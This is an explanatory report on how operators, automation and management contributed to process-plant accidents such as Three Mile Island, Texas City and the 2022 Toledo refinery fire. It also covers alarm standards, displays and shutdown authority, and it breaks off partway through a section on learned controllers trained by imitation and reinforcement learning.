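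Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong. Suppose a symptom is 10 times as likely when there is a fault as when there is none. A crew that sees it should be 99 per cent sure of a fault in a training session, where the chance of one beforehand is perhaps 90 per cent, but only 9 per cent sure on a night shift, where that chance might be 1 per cent. Experiments therefore probably overstate how quickly operators suspect a fault in a real plant. They may also overstate how often operators misdiagnose one, because researchers such as Roth and colleagues deliberately choose difficult cases.

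Short experiments leave out the beliefs that operators form over weeks or years. Experimenters cannot easily reproduce the experience of working with a drain pipe that has been too hot for weeks, or with a drum in which high levels have usually turned out to be water and amine. Such beliefs were central to the accidents, and they probably made operators harder to persuade with contrary evidence than participants who first saw the plant an hour earlier.

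Field studies capture such histories. Between 1990 and 1992, NRC teams visited plants after 17 real events, usually for one to three days, to interview staff and collect records on what helped or hindered the operators. The NRC estimated that these were a quarter to a third of the events that seriously challenged crews in that period, which implies a total of about 51 to 68. Refineries have no comparable count of upsets. The people interviewed already knew how the event had ended, and memory tends to make an early suspicion seem clearer than it was. Simulator recordings avoid this problem because they show what a crew believed before it knew the answer, but interviews help explain why an experienced crew might have believed it.

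## Was automation the cause, or the way the plants were designed and managed?

Researchers and investigators have blamed accidents like these on too much automation, automation that gave operators too little feedback, complexity, operators and managers. In the four accidents, automatic controls rarely took the wrong action. In each case, people had overridden, removed or never installed an automatic device that could have prevented the accident or made it less severe. The accidents are better explained by the work that automation left to the operators and the condition of the equipment they relied on.

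| Accident | Automatic | Manual | False signal | Was the automation or the crew right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Emergency water injection | Cutting back injection; closing the block valve | Light for the relief valve | The automation. The core would have survived if the crew had left injection running |
| Milford Haven, 1994 | Level control on each column | Fast pumping from the flare drum, which was automatic until 1991 | Flow through valve B; debutaniser level | Neither. The controller correctly commanded valve B to open, but no control cut the feed, and the crew kept the unit running |
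| Texas City, 2005 | Relief valves | Outlet valve at the bottom of the tower | Tower level; flow out of the tower | The crew wrongly kept the outlet shut. Automatic control would probably have opened it |
| Toledo, 2022 | Pump that made up the crude feed | Naphtha valve into the coker gas plant | Level in the fuel gas drum (67 per cent when full) | The crew wrongly opened the valve, but the pump had worsened the upset by adding heavy crude |

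On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a distillation tower after a month's outage. The night shift had filled the bottom of the tower until its gauge read 100 per cent. BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), the company's interim account, records that the day shift restarted the feed at 9:52 a.m., at 20,000 barrels a day (132 cubic metres an hour). The outlet valve stayed shut until 12:58 p.m.

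The board operator believed he had orders not to send liquid to the storage tanks, which were nearly full. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), someone had given this instruction by telephone, and it appeared in neither the logbook nor the start-up procedure. Technicians had calibrated the tower's level transmitter from data sheets that probably dated from 1975. It showed less than nine feet (2.7 metres) of liquid, and falling, while the level was actually rising to 158 feet (48 metres). The tower overflowed through its relief valves into a drum that vented to the open air. The vapour exploded at about 1:20 p.m., killing 15 people and injuring 180.

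Operators usually kept the outlet valve in manual during start-up because a sudden loss of flow could damage the furnace that heated the tower. If the controller's setpoint was near the normal level of six and a half feet, it would have opened the valve at a reading of almost nine feet, even though that reading was far below the actual level. The tower also had no automatic high-level feed cutoff, which the investigators considered standard in modern control systems.

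### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation can make an operator's job harder, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate a plant because they consider operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify.
2. Operators keep the remaining tasks. They have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
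3. People cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour.
4. Taking over requires practised skills and a current picture of the process. Operators who only watch lose both.
5. Operators have to take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than they would in normal running.
6. Operators get the least practice on the most reliable systems, so those systems may need the greatest investment in training.

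Practice matters partly because it helps operators interpret what they see. A skilled operator moves a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, but one who is out of practice may make it swing back and forth, and then cannot tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own poor adjustments. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over.

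She doubted that simple remedies for inattention would work. Alarms can draw attention to a fault, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they understand what they write down. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

Bainbridge's most general objection was to asking a person to check a computer's decisions. If the computer works faster and weighs more variables than a person can, the operator cannot follow each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Yet the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough. She concluded that if an operator has to check decisions in detail, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed a person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

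The accidents support the part of her argument about the tasks that automation leaves to people. Designers often automate normal operation but not start-up, and the Texas City operators were starting up a tower by hand. At Three Mile Island, the crew had little practice with the kind of leak they faced. But long, uneventful monitoring explains little in any of the four cases, because the crews were busy, often controlling equipment by hand. The operators at Three Mile Island also made things worse by overriding automation that was working. Less automatic control would probably not have prevented the accidents.

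### Norman's reply

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, agreed that operators lose touch with automated systems but blamed poor feedback. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected the resulting turn until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet (9,600 metres) before the crew recovered it.

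Norman asks us to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would have noticed that the aircraft needed more and more correction and would probably have mentioned it. The captain is not flying in either case, but the first officer, unlike the autopilot, keeps the captain informed.

He also described an accident that involved no automation, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft approaching an airport on Cape Cod. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer warned him that they were too low but did not find his silence strange, because the captain rarely answered. In a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be incapacitated, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

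Norman thought the automation of his time was at an awkward intermediate level. It could handle routine work but couldn't deal with every fault or show what it was doing. He wanted designers to make it either simpler or more capable. He suggested that they neglected feedback because an automatic device can do its job without giving any.

But Norman admitted that nobody knew how to provide good feedback for every situation. The 747's autopilot turned the pilots' control wheels as it corrected the aircraft, so they had a visible sign of the correction. Norman later took part in an informal simulator test of a similar case, a fuel leak. The second officer did not notice the wheel's position, even though he had read the report of the original incident.

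Poor feedback is a good explanation for the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island. It also fits Texas City, where the outflow meter showed 3,000 to 4,700 barrels a day with the valve shut. BP's investigators suspected a zero error, which means that the meter showed a flow when there was none. Even so, the readings did not balance. If the feed stayed at 20,000 barrels a day for the 3.1 hours before the valve opened, then

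true gain = 20,000 × 3.1 ÷ 24 = about 2,580 barrels

gain according to the meters = at least (20,000 − 4,700) × 3.1 ÷ 24 = about 1,980 barrels

The whole tower held about 3,700 barrels, so even with the false outflow, the meter readings implied that more than half a tower of liquid had accumulated. The operator did not have the two flows on one screen, and the control system did not calculate the total, although engineers could have set it up to do so without adding an instrument.

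At Milford Haven, however, a control system that gave operators more feedback would have shown them the same false flow and level readings. Norman's remedy depends on working instruments, and the company's managers are responsible for keeping them working.

In a later essay about self-driving cars, Norman argued that automation is most dangerous when it works almost all the time, because the people supervising it become complacent. Bainbridge's view is similar. They differ mainly on the remedy, with Bainbridge putting more weight on keeping operators in practice and Norman on designing equipment that gives them feedback.

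### Were the accidents normal?

In 1981 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that neither better training nor better design could have ruled out the accident. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inherent in some systems, not that they are frequent. He expected another 16 or so serious accidents or near accidents in the next 400 reactor-years of American operation. The prediction is hard to test because the total depends on what counts as a near accident.

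His theory rests on two properties of systems, complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone has time to understand it. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, describes a dam as tightly coupled but simple and a university as complex but loosely coupled. A chemical plant is both complex and tightly coupled, partly because it uses waste heat from one process to warm another, as the cracking unit at Milford Haven did.

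No part of any system is perfect, so small failures are bound to occur. In a complex system, several can combine in a way nobody foresaw, and tight coupling then spreads the effects through the plant. Adding safety devices does not solve this, because they also fail and give operators more to understand. Perrow concluded that even a well-run plant of this kind will eventually have a serious accident.

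The main objection is that companies had neglected known and inexpensive precautions. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed unanimously that a few fairly cheap changes to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argued that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explained the accident. He added that Perrow's theory applied to few accidents, and that if it was meant to take the blame off operators, a theory of management failure did this equally well.

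Perrow had already addressed the point about warnings. American nuclear plants sent the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, and which ones mattered became clear only after an accident. At Babcock & Wilcox, engineers who wanted clearer instructions on water injection waited months for an answer from the customer service division. When a colleague asked about it at the water cooler, he got an offhand reply that there was no problem. He could not tell whether "no problem" referred to overfilling the system or to uncovering the core.

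The right instruction was also less obvious then than it looks now. Some of the company's experts feared that continued injection would fill the pressurizer. Perrow reports that the new instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months, and that a revision brought them closer to the old ones. This weakens the claim that one memorandum would have solved the problem. The relief-valve light was still a design mistake, because an engineer could know that a light labelled "open" should depend on the valve's position without foreseeing a complicated accident.

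The theory fits the other accidents less well. In a pure system accident, according to the encyclopedia entry, nobody has done anything seriously wrong and there is no pressure to keep up production. The entry therefore excludes even the Bhopal gas release of 1984 and the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986, because people could have avoided both. Texas City does not qualify either. At Toledo, the overflow through a connection between two units resembles what Perrow described, but the same thing had happened there three years earlier. His theory helps explain why the operators were confused, but not why their companies left known weaknesses in place.

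### The operators or the company?

BP's interim report, published seven weeks after the Texas City explosion, focused on the people running the unit. Its investigators concluded that the accident would not have happened if the operators had followed the start-up procedure, although they acknowledged that the procedure was out of date. They wrote that the board operator overfilled and overheated the tower without understanding how this would raise the pressure, and that supervisors were absent at important stages. They also criticised reports on earlier incidents at the unit for recommending training and procedures while paying little attention to how the unit was meant to run.

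BP's final report in December 2005 still listed the failure to follow procedures as a critical factor. The trade magazine EHS Today reported that the company's investigators also found causes "many years in the making", including unclear responsibilities, poor communication and a weak understanding of major hazards. They found no evidence that anyone had knowingly put others at risk.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board instead blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of BP. Its investigators found very high liquid levels and departures from procedure in almost every start-up of the unit since 2000. BP had not investigated any of these start-ups or updated the procedure to prevent flooding. The operators on 23 March were therefore working much as people on that unit usually did, so their departures from procedure cannot alone explain why this start-up ended in an explosion.

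The investigators traced other conditions in the control room to management decisions. After BP ordered a 25 per cent cut in fixed costs in 1999, the refinery cut the number of board operators for the area from two to one. In 2003 it gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. A hazard review that year recommended a second operator during start-ups, but the refinery never provided one. By the day of the explosion, operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Supervisors knew the level transmitter had problems and still signed off the equipment checks.

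Hopkins also wrote a book on Texas City, *Failure to Learn* (2008), and the record supports its title. The refinery had investigated only three of eight known earlier releases from the same vent drum. After three serious incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, BP had also received a warning about cost targets, but it did not apply the lessons effectively at Texas City.

BP and the federal investigators agreed on many of the facts. They differed mainly in how far they investigated why the operators acted as they did. An accident can have many causes, in the sense that removing any one would have prevented it. The outlet valve is one, and the faulty transmitter may be another. Causes that would lead a different operator to make the same error are more useful for prevention.

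The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island had drawn this distinction in 1979. It considered the operators' decision to cut back the emergency cooling the major factor, but not the fundamental cause. It traced that decision to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. It held the utility, its suppliers and the NRC responsible, and concluded that, given these deficiencies, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

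Perrow, who had prepared a paper for the commission, thought the commission still blamed the operators too much, because it wrote that they should have known they were losing coolant. He preferred the Essex control room study's conclusion that the errors were due to equipment, information, procedures and training, not deficiencies in the operators. The commission considered an accident inevitable because of correctable faults, whereas Perrow believed that one would eventually happen even after people corrected them.

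The commission's verdict is more convincing than either extreme because the commission identified the action that damaged the core and explained why trained people took it. Its list of causes also led to specific changes that a company or regulator could make.

### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain an accident?

Investigators sometimes write that operators made a mistake because they had lost situation awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel objected in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that such phrases rename the mistake without explaining it. If the only evidence for the loss is the mistake itself, the explanation is circular, and no finding could prove it wrong.

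Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concept of situation awareness. Researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiological signs and people's own ratings, and can distinguish it from performance. When researchers freeze a simulator to question an operator, the operator may answer badly but still control the process well, or answer well but then choose the wrong action. Experiments can therefore disprove a claim that a new display improves awareness.

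The reply is convincing for experiments, but nobody could pause the plant at Texas City to question the operators. After an accident, investigators need evidence of what people believed that does not depend on the mistake itself. They sometimes have it, as at Toledo, where a board operator recalled thinking that the coker gas plant could store the naphtha. Reporting that belief and asking why the operator had not learned that the outlet was shut explains more than writing "loss of situation awareness".

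*Broken components versus broken systems*, a commentary on a later article by Dekker, treats the loss of awareness as a failure of the whole system rather than of one person. This describes Toledo well, where the day shift knew that the outlet was shut and the night shift did not. But saying that "the system lost awareness" is just as circular unless the investigator identifies what information did not reach the operators.

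### The upsets that nobody investigates

Knowing that an accident happened affects how people judge the plant as well as its operators. The entry *Accidents, Normal* describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before a toxic gas release in 1985. After the release, they returned and called the plant an accident waiting to happen.

Accident investigations also leave out the operators' successes. Perrow observed that operators get no credit when breaking a procedure works, but are blamed when an accident follows. Crews at Three Mile Island had bypassed emergency injection after earlier turbine trips without harm, and those occasions led to no public inquiry.

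Suppose 50 of 1,000 upsets would become accidents under automation alone, and operators who can intervene reduce that number to 10. The operators may have caused some of those 10 by overriding a working system. If investigators find an operator error in all 10, their reports will make people look like the weak point, even though the operators prevented a net 40 accidents.

The same problem affects explanations that blame management. Suppose 5 out of 100 refineries have an accident and investigators find poor maintenance at 4 of those 5. If 80 of the 100 refineries have poor maintenance, the accident rate is 5 per cent whether maintenance is good or poor. If only 40 do, the rate is 10 per cent with poor maintenance and less than 2 per cent without it. The five accident reports would look the same in either case.

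In 2004, BP's internal auditors found that 35 business units around the world shared safety deficiencies, including widespread tolerance of breaches of basic safety rules. Few of those units can have had an accident like the one at Texas City, so the deficiencies could not have been used to predict which unit was about to have one.

Warnings written before an accident are less affected by hindsight. Texas City's safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the refinery "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". Three workers had died there in 2004, so there was good reason for concern. The warning would be stronger evidence if we knew how many other refineries had written something similar and then had no deaths.

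Investigators can establish some causes from a single accident. At Texas City, they could test the transmitter and trace its false reading to the wrong calibration, and they could show that the operator's screen did not display the flows in and out side by side. Budget cuts or a poor safety culture plausibly make accidents more likely, and the cuts at Texas City reduced the number of board operators. But four accidents are not enough to determine how much such cuts raise the risk across the industry.

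## Which remedies have been tried, and how well do they work?

Companies and regulators have tried to give operators more reliable signals, clearer displays, fewer alarms and more authority to shut down. The case for automatic trips is strongest because they act whether or not anyone understands the process upset. New displays have helped operators in simulators. The evidence on alarm standards and shutdown authority mostly shows that companies adopted them, not that accidents became rarer.

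### Position sensors and automatic trips

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required nuclear plants to detect whether a relief valve was actually open, either with a position sensor on the valve or by measuring flow in its discharge pipe. Either method would have shown that the valve at Three Mile Island was open, even though its indicator light was off. A position sensor can also mislead, for example if the valve's stem moves but has broken away from the plug that blocks the flow. At Milford Haven, a sensor on valve B would probably have shown it shut while the meter beside it showed flow. The crew would not have known which reading was correct, but they would have had a reason to send someone to check the valve.

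The argument for position sensors is based on knowledge of how valves fail. Accident rates before and after nuclear plants installed them would be weak evidence of their effect, because the plants changed their training, procedures and control rooms in the same years.

A second level gauge helps only if an operator looks at it and acts. An automatic high-level trip with its own sensor does not depend on the operator, but someone has to test it, because a trip that has failed looks the same as one that has had nothing to do. On average,

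chance that the trip has failed ≈ rate of hidden failures × time between tests ÷ 2

Suppose a trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years. It will fail to act one time in 100 if technicians test it every year, and one time in 10 if they test it every 10 years. Testing can also disable a trip. The separate high-level switch at Buncefield could not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position.

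The main drawback of trips is that false alarms stop production. A refinery with 200 vessels, each with one trip sensor that triggers falsely once in 10 years, will have about 20 needless trips a year. Designers can reduce the number by fitting three sensors to each vessel and closing the valve only when at least two detect a hazard.

After the Toledo fire, the CSB asked the refinery's new owner, the Cenovus subsidiary Ohio Refining Company, to prevent overfilling with engineered controls that did not rely solely on people. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2024), the company put such controls in the crude unit and the coker gas plant. The CSB kept the recommendation open in December 2024 because it covered every vessel in the refinery, and the other vessels still needed attention.

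A trip can also move the problem to another vessel. Closing the naphtha valve automatically would have kept liquid out of Toledo's fuel gas system, but the overhead drum was nearly full and its naphtha still needed an outlet, so the operators would soon have had to cut the crude feed anyway.

### Procedures that work without a diagnosis

The emergency procedures at Three Mile Island required operators to decide what kind of accident they faced and then follow the procedure for it. After the accident, the NRC had utilities write procedures based on symptoms. Crews now check a few conditions that matter in any accident, such as whether the core is cool, the steam generators can remove heat and the coolant loop has enough water. If a condition is not met, they follow steps to restore it, whatever the cause.

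The rule for stopping emergency injection shows how this works. In broad terms, procedures for Westinghouse reactors let a crew stop injection only if all of these are true:

- the water in the loop is well below its boiling point
- at least one steam generator can remove heat, or has enough feedwater to do so
- the pressure is steady or rising
- the pressurizer has enough water in it.

When the operators at Three Mile Island cut injection, the pressurizer level was the only clear reason to do so. The pressure was falling, the steam generators had boiled dry, and the loop began to boil about a minute later. A crew following this rule would have left injection running even if they never suspected the relief valve.

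Modern emergency procedures reduce but do not remove the need for a diagnosis. The crews that Roth and colleagues tested had these procedures, and two crews still left injection off at first during a leak.

Refineries could use similar rules. At Texas City, a rule might have required the board operator to stop the feed once the meters showed that 500 barrels more had gone in than come out. Even with the false outflow reading, the gap was at least 15,300 barrels a day, or about 640 an hour. The feed would have stopped at about 10:40 a.m., more than two and a half hours before the explosion, without the operator having to work out which gauge was wrong. Engineers would have to set the limit high enough to allow for the liquid that the unit retains during a normal start-up.

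### Displays that show the balance

Most control-room screens show a diagram of the equipment with a number beside each instrument. The operator has to work out how the numbers should relate. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, is meant to make those relations visible. Designers who use it start from the purposes of the process and the physical laws it obeys, including mass and energy balances.

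One such display shows the flow into a tank as a bar at the top and the flow out as a bar at the bottom, with a line joining their ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal. When more liquid enters than leaves, it slopes, and the slope shows how fast the level should be rising. If the line slopes and the level stays still, at least one instrument is wrong or liquid is escaping. An operator can see this without calculating anything. As with any balance, a false flow reading can make the display look normal, as it would have on the debutaniser at Milford Haven.

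Jamieson (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control*, noted that ecological displays had led to more effective monitoring and control than conventional ones in laboratory simulators. He then had professional operators test two versions on a simulated petrochemical process, one purely ecological and one that added information about their usual tasks. Operators with the combined version finished sooner and made fewer control moves than those with the plant's existing displays. This suggests that operators need to see the limits and targets they work to as well as physical balances.

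The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium tested a different display design with the Canadian plastics and chemicals company Nova Chemicals. ASM displays typically give an overview of the whole unit, use muted colours for normal conditions and keep bright colours for abnormal ones. One group of operators handled simulated upsets with traditional displays and another with ASM displays.

| Measure | Traditional screens | ASM screens |
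|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | About 96% |
| Average time to deal with an upset | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

The scores come from Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface*, which gives the improvement as 26 per cent, apparently meaning percentage points. The times come from a display-design consultant's article in PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue*. Completion times also varied much less with the ASM screens, according to Chemical Processing. The reduced variation may matter more than the average time, because accidents are more likely to involve the slowest responses than typical ones.

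Seven and a half minutes is a large saving compared with the ten minutes that naphtha took to reach a furnace at Toledo after the fuel gas drum's alarm. But the ASM screens changed many features together, so the test can't show which ones helped. People with a stake in the design also produced much of the work on it. Errington, DeMaere and Wade wrote *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (2005) for Nova and a consultancy called Human Centered Solutions, and DeMaere had moved from Nova to the consultancy by the time the paper appeared.

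The researchers also estimated how much money the screens would save. They combined the simulator results with the plant's records of past incidents and their costs, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. This forecast assumes that the screens help operators as much on a night shift as they did in a test, and it does not show that a plant with the new screens had fewer incidents.

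### How the standards reduce alarms

EEMUA's guide, publication 191, is in its fourth edition (2024). The main American standard is ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and the CSB examined the 2016 edition after the Toledo fire. The international standard, IEC 62682, drew on ISA-18.2 and reached its second edition in 2022. All three treat alarms as something a company has to design and maintain, rather than a setting that any engineer can switch on.

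A company begins by writing an alarm philosophy, a document that sets its rules for alarms. ISA's *From Alarm Floods to Highly Protected Status* describes how a site run by the chemical company Solvay did this. The site first measured its alarm performance. Consultants then trained operations, engineering and maintenance staff for a day and led a two-day workshop to draft the document.

Staff next review every alarm, a process that engineers call rationalization. They ask what the operator should do in response, what will happen if nobody does it and how much time there is. The CSB notes that an alarm can go to another system if the only response is to pass a message to someone else. The answers also set each alarm's priority, so an alarm for a drum that will overflow in five minutes should rank above one for a similar drum that has an hour left.

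Some simple settings prevent the same alarm from sounding repeatedly. Suppose a level alarm sounds at 80 per cent and the reading wavers between 79 and 81. Without a deadband, the alarm clears and sounds again with each swing. With a deadband of 3 per cent, it does not clear until the level falls to 77, so the operator hears it once. An on-delay has a similar effect because the alarm sounds only after the reading has stayed past the limit for a set time.

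The CSB concluded that if Toledo had made fuller use of these settings, the flood would have been more manageable and the operators could have prevented or stopped the flow of naphtha. The alarm record gives less reason for confidence. In the 75 minutes before the fire, the alarms came from 203 different sources. If every source had sounded only once, then

alarms in 10 minutes = 203 ÷ 7.5 = 27

That is still nearly three times the usual threshold for one operator, and more than 13 for each of the two on duty.

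To reduce the number of alarms further, a control system has to suppress those that are true but useless. When a compressor stops, for example, low flow and low pressure around it are expected, so state-based alarming can turn off the alarms for them until the compressor restarts. The system can also group related alarms and show the operator just one.

Alarm suppression works only if the control system correctly identifies the plant's state. Toledo's staff regarded the coker gas plant as bypassed, although one path into it was still open. If the alarm logic had also treated it as bypassed, it might have silenced the absorber stripper's level alarms while naphtha was filling the tower, leaving the operators with no warning.

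### Why a monthly target can hide a bad shift

The monthly limit of about 1 per cent of time in flood comes from ISA-18.2. The CSB objected that it permits far too much flooding at once:

permitted time in flood = 0.01 × 30 days × 24 hours = 7.2 hours

A console that scores 1 per cent for the month has spent about 7.2 hours in alarm flood. Those hours could be split into 43 separate 10-minute periods, spread over most of the month's 60 shifts, so that each operator would have a short burst of alarms and then time to recover. They could also all fall in one 12-hour shift, and the operator on that shift would spend 60 per cent of it in flood.

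The target also doesn't measure how bad each flood is. A 10-minute period with 11 alarms counts the same as one with 281, the most the Toledo night shift had in any such period before the fire.

Most months in 2022 met ISA's targets. The exceptions were July and August, when units were starting up. The day of the fire would have exceeded the monthly target by itself, with about 13 hours in alarm flood even counting only the time before the fire. But a monthly average is available only after the month ends, and the target did not prompt the refinery to study its shorter upsets beforehand.

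Ways to measure the alarm load from a single upset already existed. EEMUA describes 20 to 100 alarms in the 10 minutes after an upset as "hard to cope with", and the ASM Consortium recommends a review whenever the peak exceeds 50 alarms in 10 minutes. Before the fire, Toledo had peaks above 50 for four hours. ISA tells companies to record the number, length, alarm count and peak rate of their alarm floods, but it sets no targets for them. In June 2024 the CSB asked ISA to add targets.

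ISA has agreed to do the work but had not finished it when the CSB last reviewed the recommendation in May 2025. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), ISA supplied a plan and a timetable, and the board kept the recommendation open and rated ISA's response acceptable.

The Toledo refinery moved faster, issuing a new alarm philosophy in June 2023. It included state-based alarming and the suppression of irrelevant alarms after a major trip, but judged alarm floods by the share of the month they took up. The CSB asked the refinery to use EEMUA's figures for upsets too. The refinery now checks its flood figures daily and monthly, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* on the request. When a console exceeds a set number of alarms in 10 minutes, the event goes on a list, and the process control team has to find a remedy before closing it.

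The CSB closed this recommendation in December 2024. It accepted the company's statement that the crude unit's alarms had improved significantly, but published no figures. The closure shows that the refinery did what the CSB asked, but only another large upset or a realistic simulator test could show whether operators can now follow an upset like the one in 2022.

### Authority to shut down early

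Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a job or process that seems unsafe, even if the crew cannot explain what the plant is doing. Insurance Journal (2024) reported the CSB's finding that the Toledo refinery had failed to use this authority, or any other means, to shut down or circulate hot oil in time. The CSB also asked the refinery to improve how staff bring a process to a safe state.

People hesitate to use the authority because the cost of a shutdown is certain and the accident is not. The company put the damage from the Toledo fire at $597 million. Suppose an early shutdown costs $2 million and would always prevent such a fire. On money alone, it pays if

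chance of a fire > 2 ÷ 597 = 0.34 per cent, or about 1 in 300

No operator can judge a chance as small as 1 in 300 during an upset. The calculation behind that figure leaves out the deaths of two workers, and including them would justify shutting down at still lower odds. Even if operators shut down only when the chance was exactly 1 in 300, about 299 of every 300 shutdowns would prove unnecessary. Managers who judge each shutdown by whether an accident was about to happen will therefore teach operators to wait too long. This is another reason to fix shutdown limits in advance, which nobody had done at Milford Haven.

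Production pressure weakens training in a similar way. Simulator practice costs money and takes operators off shift, while its benefit, preventing accidents, is hard to see. At Texas City, BP had cut the central training staff from 28 to eight, and operators had no simulator on which to practise start-ups and upsets. American nuclear operators have to pass a simulator test to get a licence, but US law does not require one for refinery board operators.

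Practice should help most with faults that a simulator can reproduce. Crews also need to practice deciding to shut the unit down, because if they save it in every simulator session, they learn to keep going. Even good training cannot determine how a manager will react to a shutdown.

The legal backing for stop-work authority in the US is now in doubt. A 2024 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule included this authority for many hazardous processes. In February 2026, the agency proposed changes to that rule in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The changes would rescind the stop-work provisions, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*. Tabuchi's *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy* (2026) reports that the CSB's two remaining members publicly urged the EPA to keep the provisions.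 Companies can still grant stop-work authority on their own, as the Toledo case shows, but it does little if nobody uses it.

### Who checks that the remedies are in place?

The CSB cannot fine a company or order it to change anything. It issued seven recommendations after the Toledo fire, and it follows up by asking the recipients what they have done. This approach works when a company cooperates. Yenkin-Majestic, a resin maker in Ohio, has not substantively answered five recommendations that the board issued in 2023 after a fatal explosion, according to Processing Magazine's *CSB renews call for safety action after fatal Ohio resin plant explosion*. On 1 September 2026, the company pleaded guilty to federal charges over the explosion. The CSB wrote again nine days later and got no reply.

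The board may not last. By law it should have five members, but it has had two since July 2025. Both must agree before it can approve a report, according to EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026). If only one member remained, that member could approve a budget but not an investigation report or safety recommendation. Both members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness*.

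The White House wants to close the CSB. The agency's *Budget Request FY 2027* consists of little more than a statement that the president proposes to give it no funding. This is the sixth such attempt since 2017, and Safety+Health reports that Congress rejected all the earlier ones. A House subcommittee approved $8.2 million for 2027, about 41 per cent less than the $14 million for 2026. According to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), a stopgap law extends 2026 funding levels until 11 December 2026, which should keep the CSB open until then.

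The board must also vote to change the status of a recommendation. If the Senate confirms nobody by February, the CSB would have no members to decide whether ISA and the Toledo refinery had done enough, even if ISA published its new alarm targets and the refinery protected its remaining vessels.

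## What do learned controllers do in plants today, and what can operators see of them?

In the accidents described so far, the controllers followed rules that engineers had written. Some refineries and chemical plants now also run learned controllers, which engineers fit to plant data, operator records or simulations. One has operated two valves on a Japanese distillation column since 2022, and others adjust setpoints in refineries. Operators can see the controller's moves, and sometimes its forecasts, but they cannot read its rule or tell why it made a particular move.

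### Written rules, forecasts and learned policies

In the earlier example, the drum's controller opened the valve by two percentage points for every point of level above the setpoint. Anyone who knows the level reading can check the valve change by hand.

Model predictive control, which refineries usually call advanced process control (APC), relies on a forecast instead. Suppose the drum is 65 per cent full, so it holds 5 cubic metres too much, and 30 cubic metres flow in each hour. Each percentage point of valve opening lets out 0.75 cubic metres an hour. With the valve at 50 per cent, the drum loses 7.5 cubic metres an hour and returns to its target in 40 minutes. At 60 per cent it takes 20 minutes, but the next vessel receives a bigger surge. The controller compares many possible sequences of moves and picks the one with the lowest cost:

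cost = sum of (forecast level − setpoint)² + λ × sum of (change in valve opening)²

Engineers choose λ according to how much they want to avoid abrupt moves. The controller makes the first move in the best sequence, takes new readings and repeats the calculation. Engineers often fit the forecasting model to plant data, but they can inspect the model, the objective function and the limits separately. Travis Legrande of the Utah refiner Big West Oil and Mitchell McCloud of the software company Imubit write in PTQ (2025) that refiners accept the usual linear models because they are well understood and easy to explain.

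A learned controller typically does much less calculation while the plant is running. It applies a function called a policy, written π, which turns the latest readings x into a move:

move = π(x)

The policy is often a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers beforehand by training the network, either to imitate operators or to earn a reward.

### Imitating operators

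For imitation, engineers take the plant's records and pair the readings at each moment with what the operator did next. A training program runs the policy on each set of readings, compares its move with the operator's and adjusts the numbers to shrink the difference. Its objective is to

minimise the average of (π(x) − operator's move)²

Engineers then check the policy on records they kept out of the training.

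Training a policy on records of operators' actions requires neither a simulator nor a definition of good control, but the policy can only be as good as the records. Suppose one operator responds to a high level by opening the drum's outlet valve to 60 per cent, while another leaves it at 40 and cuts the feed. A policy fitted only to the outlet valve will average the two and open it to 50 per cent, which neither operator did. Operators also act on information the records leave out, such as a radio call from someone at the vessel.

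Small errors can also build up. A slightly wrong move takes the plant to a condition operators rarely let it reach. The policy was trained on few examples of that condition, so its next move is likely to be worse.

### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy makes a move in a simulator, which calculates the next readings. A program scores the result with a number called the reward. Over many runs, it adjusts the policy to favour moves that lead to higher total rewards. The objective is to

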